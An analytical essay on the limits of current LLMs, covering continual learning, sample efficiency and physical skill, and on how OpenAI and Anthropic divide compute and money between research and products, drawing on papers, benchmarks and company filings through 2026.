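A company usually serves the same weights to all its users. If the model learned from one customer's files by changing those weights, every other customer would get the changed model. The company could keep separate weights for each customer, but updating them could still cause catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights contribute to many abilities and a change that improves one can harm others.

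In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a small model with 1.3 billion parameters and checked how well it still answered a separate set of questions. Ordinary training, which can adjust every weight, cut its score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, cut it by 71%.

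Their own method cut the score by only 11% and taught the model at least as many of the new facts. They replaced part of the network with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model consults only a few for each token. To store a fact, the training changes just the 500 slots with the highest scores:

score = slot's share of the lookups for this fact × ln(1,001 ÷ (b + 1))

Here b is the number of batches of ordinary web text, out of 1,000, that also use the slot. A slot that every batch uses probably holds something general, such as grammar. Its score is zero because ln 1 is zero, so training does not change it. If no batch uses the slot, its share is multiplied by 6.9.

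*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory slots of this kind to pretrained models and also finds little forgetting. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep today's LLMs, because Javed thought developers would have to train a new model from scratch to get lasting learning.

According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), the most reliable remedy so far is a simpler one, mixing old training data with the new. But the old data keeps accumulating. An agent that retrained every night on everything it had seen since January would process 183 times as much data in a year as one that trained on each day's data once.

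Engineers can therefore reduce forgetting, at least in small models learning trivia. Nobody knows yet whether the same methods would let a large model learn a job over several months, because a job requires judgement and habits as well as facts.

### Memory outside the weights

For now, agents mostly carry their experience forward as text, in a long context window, written notes or a searchable database. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much experience a context window could hold. At two screenshots a second, a million tokens would hold about half an hour of computer work, and 10 billion would hold eight months of round-the-clock recording, or nearly three years of eight-hour working days. If a written record of what someone reads and thinks is enough, a year takes only about 35 million tokens.

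Epoch AI found that context windows had been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a million-token window would grow to 10 billion tokens in under three years. But Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that window sizes had stayed in much the same range for about two years. Amodei answered that nothing prevents longer windows and that the remaining problems are engineering. One of those problems is the cost of running them, which led Google to decide against releasing a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

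Models also use long windows imperfectly. In a test where they manage a vending machine business, some start acting erratically and lose a lot of money well before the window is full. Searching a database avoids filling the window, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) explains that searches get worse as the database grows, because outdated and low-quality notes crowd out the useful ones.

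*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents gain from experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names. It can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it helps to remember, for example, that "vrf" means "verified". Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

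A strong model might do well on such a task without learning anything, so the researchers also run each agent with its memory wiped before every question:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the whole history in its context window. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead, and a dedicated memory system called ACE gained 8.6% at the highest cost of any system. Agents often stuck to a mistaken early belief even after feedback that their answers were wrong. These models date from the first half of 2026, but the results cast some doubt on the idea that better note-taking software will soon solve the problem.

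Scores on a newer benchmark make the models look worse than they are. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the tasks. But to pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, and the checklists average 27 items. An agent with an independent 97% chance of getting each item right would pass a 27-item level only about 44% of the time. Failing one level also ends the task, and the remaining levels count as failures.

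Opus 5's pass rate didn't fall steadily at later levels. It passed 66% of the second levels it attempted, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth, although many of the harder tasks had dropped out by then. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require another run with the agent's memory reset before each task.

### Whether workers are safe until models can learn

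On the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), Patel made the best-known argument that this gap matters. He had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools to tidy transcripts and pick clips, and rated the results five out of ten. He still hired people, because an editor learns what he and his audience like, while a model starts afresh each session. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. He argued that no beginner could learn to play Charlie Parker from such notes, however good they were.

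He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the laboratories would probably release a partial version of this ability in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

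Amodei told Patel that coding agents are a counterexample. He rarely hears people complain that Claude hasn't worked at a company for a year, because Claude can read the whole codebase into its context. Patel objected that most jobs have no external memory like a codebase. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a new programmer might spend six months learning what the model picks up by reading. For video editing, he expects a future model to study the old edits, read the audience's comments and ask Patel's staff questions.

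This answer works best where someone has written down the useful knowledge or can explain it, but Patel's editors may not be able to say why one cut works better than another. Amodei describes learning in context as a little weaker and shorter-term than learning on the job. He also thinks there is a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Patel's essay that a lack of lasting learning wasn't the bottleneck for most useful tasks. He argued that models couldn't yet match what people could program in three hours, so what could be learned in six months hardly mattered. That was a good objection in June 2025, but it has become weaker as METR's time horizons have grown beyond 16 hours, because the work that models still can't do increasingly depends on what people learn over weeks or months.

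Some people doubt that any amount of context would be enough. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model can only choose among the ideas its training has prepared it to consider, and that the right idea may lie far outside them, however much text it reads. Astra's success in unfamiliar games shows that models can learn a lot in context, but mastering a profession takes years rather than the hours needed for a game.

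Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two ways of learning directly. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or answering requests about one database. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored them before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. It then put one of its attempts into its context, updated its weights by reinforcement learning, or did both. With the best policy for choosing which attempts to keep, the average success rates were:

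| | Weights fixed | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts in context | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| Earlier attempts in context | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context helped more than twice as much as weight updates. This supports Amodei, but the streams were short, with 21 to 44 tasks each. In the longest, the database stream, weight updates alone and context alone both reached about 33%. That may be chance, or weight updates may help more as experience accumulates.

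The combination added only about two points. When the model could see its past attempts, it increasingly submitted database fixes without running any queries to check them. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking.

### Learning from little

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. Researchers would ideally measure it by counting the practice a person and a model each need to reach the same standard, but people disagree about what counts as practice. For example, a journalist at Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, or about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour.

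| What counts as the person's practice | Hours | Waymo's hours ÷ person's |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figure for driving practice | 20 | 333,000 |
| Supervised driving in Florida | 50 | 133,000 |
| All waking hours up to the age of 17 | 99,000 | 67 |

The last row reflects a point someone made in reply to LeCun's post, that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. She already knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. All three ratios also overstate how much driving Waymo needed to learn, because its cars drove many of those miles after they were good enough to carry passengers. But the ratios also leave out billions of simulated miles. The size of the true gap is very uncertain, but people almost certainly learn from less.

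The gap is easier to see in language, where a model trains on over a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears. Amodei concedes this is a puzzle. He suggests that pretraining lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a model, unlike a baby's brain, starts from random weights.

Larger models do learn from less text, but the scaling laws suggest that size alone won't close the gap. By the corrected version of the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, a network ten times the size of Chinchilla would reach Chinchilla's loss with about 390 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. An infinitely large one would still need about 190 billion, more than a thousand times what a child hears. (Predicting web text isn't the skill a child acquires, and the formula is shaky this far out, so this is only a rough guide.)

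Models are inefficient learners mainly in training, when they store new information in their weights. A trained model can use a fact that appears once in its context, but to put facts into the weights, Lin and colleagues trained their model on 64 sequences for each fact, using different wordings to fill the batch. In context, current models can sometimes beat people, as Astra did when it finished most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median player.

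An expensive training run may not matter much if a company can copy the result. Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model to do payroll and $20,000 to train a person. The model is cheaper once it does the work of more than 5,000 people, since further copies need no training. Greenblatt calls this "learn once deploy many" and expects it to make up for much of the inefficiency in how models learn. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people.

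The calculation doesn't work for knowledge that only one employer needs. Nobody will spend $100 million to teach a model Patel's taste in clips, and no amount of money would buy a million examples of it. Sample efficiency and continual learning therefore matter most for the same jobs, and a model would need both to learn its employer's habits from a few corrections.

Greenblatt also points out that a model that learned as much per operation as a person does would become vastly superhuman. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at around 3 × 10^23 operations, so a training run of 10^27 operations uses as much computation as more than 3,000 lifetimes. Training runs of about this size haven't produced such a model, which suggests that the method is still much less efficient than the brain.

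### Physical skill

LeCun's standard for driving is level 5, meaning a car can drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers without a driver, but only in certain areas, so they don't meet this standard. Another of LeCun's critics called them superhuman already. That claim depends on how often they crash compared with people driving on the same roads, so mileage can't establish it. Transformer reports that the taxis still occasionally drive in circles for no obvious reason, and that one ran over a shop cat.

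The successes and failures of self-driving cars are weak evidence about LLMs, because Waymo's driving model is, according to Transformer, a different kind of system. LeCun has a fair point against Musk's word "superintelligence", since no single system can both drive and write an article. But he can't use slow progress in one kind of AI as evidence that another kind has reached its limit.

Robots allow a more direct comparison, but the results so far don't show which approach is better because the systems were tested on different kinds of tasks. V-JEPA 2, the kind of system LeCun favors, coped with unfamiliar objects, which tests perception and control. π0, which is built on a language model, failed at the four-block Tower of Hanoi, which also requires a long plan. Both systems are still far from matching an 8-year-old who can clear a table in a stranger's house.

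Whether these gaps matter depends on the definition of AGI. Hassabis's definition includes physical skill, while Legg's minimal AGI and the 100-point score don't. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is ambiguous on this point, since much of that work involves lifting, driving, cooking or nursing.

There is a good argument for leaving physical skill out of the definition of AGI. A person who is paralysed from the neck down has general intelligence, and a machine that could run a hospital by instructing its staff would be extraordinary even if it couldn't change a bandage. But that person still understands what happens when somebody drops a tray, and LeCun's deeper claim is that LLMs lack this understanding. He thinks that if a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours and a machine can't learn it from billions, the machine lacks a way of learning that it will need for other tasks too.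 He could be right about this even if AGI is defined without physical skill.

### Results that would count for or against LLMs

The most useful test of lasting learning would put an LLM agent in one job for six months, alongside a new employee and a copy of the agent whose memory is erased every night. If the agent's lead over the copy kept growing for as long as the employee kept improving, that would be evidence that LLMs can learn lastingly. If the lead stopped growing after a few weeks, that would be evidence against notes and long contexts as a substitute for learning, but it would count against LLMs more generally only if updating the weights didn't help either. If weight updates did work, supporters of scaling would be right that LLMs can get there, but only with a new method, as critics had argued.

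Researchers can test how well models learn from little by counting the examples each new model needs to master work that didn't exist when developers trained it, such as using a company's new accounting system. A steady fall towards the number a person needs would favour the present approach, particularly if the skill also carried over to the next system. Sutskever's and Sutton's criticisms would look stronger if models still needed thousands of attempts in a purpose-built environment to learn each new system.

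In robotics, researchers could give an LLM-based system and a JEPA-based one the same robot, the same few hours of practice and a house that neither has seen. If the LLM-based robot learned to clear a table at least as well as the other, LeCun would lose his best example. If it consistently needed far more practice, that would support his view that predicting tokens is a poor way to learn about the physical world. People who define AGI by office work could still reasonably say that the result didn't matter to them.

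## Where the laboratories put their compute, money and people

Kilcher thought in 2025 that companies had turned from the research that would close these gaps to refining products. If he was right, research spending should be falling or going mostly to small improvements on existing methods. Company leaders should also be favouring sales over research when both need the same chips, and important new methods should have become rare. Company accounts are good evidence of how much companies spend on research, but much weaker evidence of what kind of research it is.

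### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development ($3 billion for training and $2 billion for research) and $1.8 billion on answering users. The research figure is partly a guess, because press reports gave only a $1 billion charge spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. The assumption matters little, since any period from one to three years puts research and training at between 69% and 77% of the total. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The figures also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

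In 2025 OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its research spending still grew. The $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 was roughly triple its 2025 budget, which must therefore have been about $17 billion. Half of that is over $8 billion, about two thirds more than it spent on research compute in 2024. Spending on compute for users grew more than fourfold over the same year.

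Leaked accounts make OpenAI's spending look more research-heavy. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, from Where's Your Ed At, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion for the cost of revenue and $0.53 billion for sales in 2025. These payments may include charges other than compute, and OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, so the split need not match Epoch AI's. By either measure, research took a smaller share than in 2024.

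Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* worked out the split from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before its IPO. The results are limits rather than exact percentages, because the cost of serving customers can include things other than compute.

| | Research, training and internal use | Serving and selling to users | Research share |
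|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025, from its total budget | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.6 billion | about 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at most $1.1 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |

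Anthropic kept about two thirds of its compute for training, research and its own use, and this choice is more telling because its chips were scarce. The company reports that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that it runs its chips as a single pool for all purposes. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7, so it could have earned more that year by moving chips from research to customers.

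Kilcher could answer that a new model is next year's product, so training one is a commercial decision too. Anthropic calls its business "pay-for-intelligence", which supports this argument. "Internal use" also includes employees running Claude, some of whom presumably work on product features.

OpenAI expects to return to a split like Anthropic's. It forecasts spending $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, and The Decoder reports that nearly $440 billion of that, about two thirds, is for training. The forecast comes from internal documents that The Information obtained, and OpenAI can change its plans. *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* reports that the forecasts in these documents also include revenue from advertising and hardware, so OpenAI plans to expand both its products and its training.

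### What "research and development" includes

In company accounts, research and development includes the salaries of both an engineer who improves ChatGPT's router and someone looking for a replacement for the transformer. Kilcher's argument depends on the difference between these two jobs.

One way to look inside the total is to ask how much goes on final training runs, the ones that produce the released models. Epoch AI estimated the largest of OpenAI's for that period, GPT-4.5's, from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip:

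low: 40,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 = $130 million

high: 100,000 chips × 165 days × 24 hours × $3 = $1.19 billion

The true cost is probably well inside this range, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction for it to reach either end. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share for all of OpenAI's released models at 9.6%. The other 90% went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

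That 90% doesn't show that a company is looking for a breakthrough, because two Chinese companies that are behind the leaders also spent most of their research compute on things other than final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they sold shares in January 2026, and their final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of it. Denain and Wu expected both companies to need fewer experiments than the leaders because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai doesn't fit it. Many of the experiments may test which mixture of data works best, or whether a known method still works in a bigger model.

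The shares also overstate how much computing goes to experiments. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while somebody fixes a failed one, but developers keep them much busier during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation.

### Customers now pay for some of the research

| Revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | about $3.7 billion | about $13 billion | – |
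| Anthropic | $41 million | $386 million | $4.59 billion | $33.24 billion |

These figures aren't equally reliable. OpenAI's 2024 figure comes from press reports, and its 2025 figure comes from the leaked accounts, which the Financial Times described as audited, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Anthropic's annual figures come from its prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. US rules require an auditor to check a prospectus's annual figures, but part-year figures are usually unaudited, so it is safest to treat Anthropic's 2026 figures as unaudited.

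OpenAI spent more on research and development than it made in revenue in both 2024 and 2025. This spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, according to TechSpot, and made up more than half of the company's total spending in 2025. Sales and marketing cost nearly $6 billion that year. Research spending grew 2.5-fold while revenue grew 3.5-fold, so research spending fell relative to revenue.

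Revenue from customers now covers much of the spending that investors used to fund at Anthropic. In the first half of 2025, the company had $0.14 billion of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, while compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion. In the first half of 2026, it had $13.9 billion left, and compute for those purposes cost $5.9 billion. It still made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months because of marketing, salaries and other costs, but it made its first quarterly operating profit between April and June.

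Products do pay for research, as Todd expected, but they may also narrow it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of the company's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. A company that earns its money this way has a strong reason to study coding agents and very little reason to study how a robot might learn to clear a table. If Sutskever is right that models need a better way of generalising, customers would eventually benefit greatly from one, but none of them will pay for the failed attempts to find it.

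Some commercially attractive research is far from routine, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company could pursue that plan purely for profit and still produce a fundamental advance.

### Research outside the big laboratories

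Many of the people most interested in other methods now run their own companies, including LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Sutskever (SSI). Research on new foundations may therefore have moved elsewhere rather than declined. If so, Kilcher would be wrong about the field even if he were right about OpenAI.

AlexNet showed that a small team can make a discovery with very little computing power. But testing an idea in a very large model takes far more than most small companies have, so they may have to sell the idea to a big laboratory, or publish it and hope that one adopts it.

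### What developers have changed since GPT-4

Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, names the main focus of LLM development for each year. He chooses cheap methods of fine-tuning small models for 2023, better-designed training data for 2024, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks for 2025. His review and the models discussed in it suggest this list of the main changes since GPT-4:

| Change | What developers do | Main benefit |
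|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Follow general pretraining with synthetic text, specialist data and long documents | More skill in chosen fields |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Reward answers that pass an automatic check | Harder problems in mathematics and code |
| Sparse expert layers | Use a small part of the network for each token | Lower cost |
| New attention designs | Store less, or compare fewer tokens | Lower cost, especially on long texts |
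| More inference compute | Let the model reason for longer or make several attempts | Better answers at a higher price |
| Training with tools | Teach the model to search and calculate | Fewer invented facts |

A sparse expert layer splits part of the network into many small networks called experts, and a router inside the model picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and each token uses four, the layer can store 64 experts' worth of knowledge while doing only a sixteenth of the arithmetic. (This router has nothing to do with the one in ChatGPT, which picks a whole model for each question.)

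The new attention designs reduce a different part of the computation. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with the tokens before it and draws information from them. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons, and a text twice as long requires four times as many. A sliding window reduces this number by comparing each token only with those within a fixed distance before it. A window of 4,000 tokens cuts the comparisons to about 400 million, but information from tokens before the window is no longer directly available.

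Some newer models, including Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, go further. Part of their network replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so the computation there only doubles when the text doubles in length. The summary can't hold everything, which is one reason developers keep some ordinary attention layers.

Most of these changes to the network's design make models cheaper rather than directly more capable, as one would expect from companies refining a product. Raschka says the savings make sense because the companies lose so much money serving their models. But a laboratory can also use the savings to train a larger model or let a model reason for longer, so they often lead to more capable models later.

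Text diffusion models are a more radical design. They start with a scrambled or blank passage and fill in many words at once, instead of writing one token after another. The largest at the end of 2025, LLaDA 2.0, had 100 billion parameters and performed about as well as an ordinary model with 30 billion. Raschka expected the best models to remain transformers for at least a couple more years.

### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

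Reinforcement learning is the one change on the list that people might reasonably call fundamental. OpenAI's o1 came first, but OpenAI didn't publish the details of its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that other developers could copy. It uses an algorithm called GRPO, which works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, say eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two are right, so the average is 0.25.
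3. The training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

4. The two right attempts get +1.73 each and the six wrong ones get −0.58. Training makes the choices in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

PPO, the algorithm used to train the original ChatGPT, needs a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which is simpler and takes less compute. Researchers soon improved it. If all eight attempts at a problem pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so one team filtered out those problems. Another stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Raschka found that changes like these made a huge difference, because bad updates stopped ruining his training runs.

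Training with an automatic checker is arguably a breakthrough because it removed a bottleneck. Earlier post-training depended on people to write good answers or say which of two answers they preferred, which gets expensive. An automatic checker can mark as many attempts as a laboratory can generate. The gains were also large. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

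But very little of it was new. Reinforcement learning is decades old, researchers were already prompting models to reason step by step in 2022, and the network is still a transformer that generates one token at a time. Raschka calls DeepSeek's approach new "or at least modified".

The low cost of the method fits both views. DeepSeek said that turning its existing model, V3, into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, about 6% of the roughly $5 million spent on V3's final training run. Those who call the method a breakthrough can argue that a good idea achieved what another huge training run couldn't, while critics can argue that it was cheap because the extra training only brought out an ability V3 already had.

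The critic may be more right about some problems than others. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, so that it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. Now suppose the pretrained model would succeed once in a billion attempts. No one would ever see it succeed, so a trained model that solves the problem reliably has, in practice, gained a new ability.

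If combining known parts in a way that works much better doesn't count as a breakthrough, neither reasoning models nor the transformer qualifies. Translation systems already used attention before the transformer, whose inventors showed that a network could do without the older components around it. Reasoning models seem to fit "standard breakthrough", the middle size on Khoja and Hiscott's scale.

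This doesn't refute Kilcher's claim that the era of big advances was over, however, because o1 came out almost a year before his video. The newer published candidates for a big advance are modest. In late 2025 DeepSeek trained a mathematics model by having a second LLM score its explanations as well as its final answers, which may help in subjects where no program can check the answer. Raschka saw no substantial breakthrough in continual learning that year, despite all the talk about it.

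The best candidate for a breakthrough since then is whatever lowered OpenAI's pretraining loss so sharply in 2026, which outsiders can't examine. It could be one important idea, or better data and many small improvements. Lists like Raschka's inevitably draw mostly on open models, because their developers explain how they work. A shortage of published breakthroughs is therefore weak evidence that the closed laboratories haven't had any.

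### When research and sales conflict

OpenAI has sometimes favored products and sometimes research. It could have scaled up GPT-5's post-training before releasing it, but that would have taken more time and compute, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably held back because of strong market pressure. If so, the release schedule limited the research, as Kilcher suspected. Seven months later, OpenAI shut down its Sora product, partly to free chips for pretraining Spud.

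Both companies have also accepted delays for the sake of safety, which a company that cared only about this quarter's sales would have resisted. OpenAI gave up its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports.

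But the delays are poor evidence of whether the companies put research ahead of products. A carmaker that recalls a model with faulty brakes also gives up sales, and it is still a product company. Postponing a training run slows both research and products, so the delays show only that safety can override both.

It is also unclear how far this restraint would go. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus and concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

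Shareholders can't force Anthropic to choose sales over research, because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a trust with no financial stake elects four of its seven directors. Suppliers may have more influence. Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments add up to about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing power and related infrastructure, and the company must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can pay for now, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised about $80 billion from the share sale. From early 2027 it can cancel its contract with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice, but it can't cancel its deals with Google and Broadcom, which total more than $270 billion. If revenue stopped growing, it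 would therefore have a strong reason to move chips from research to paying customers.
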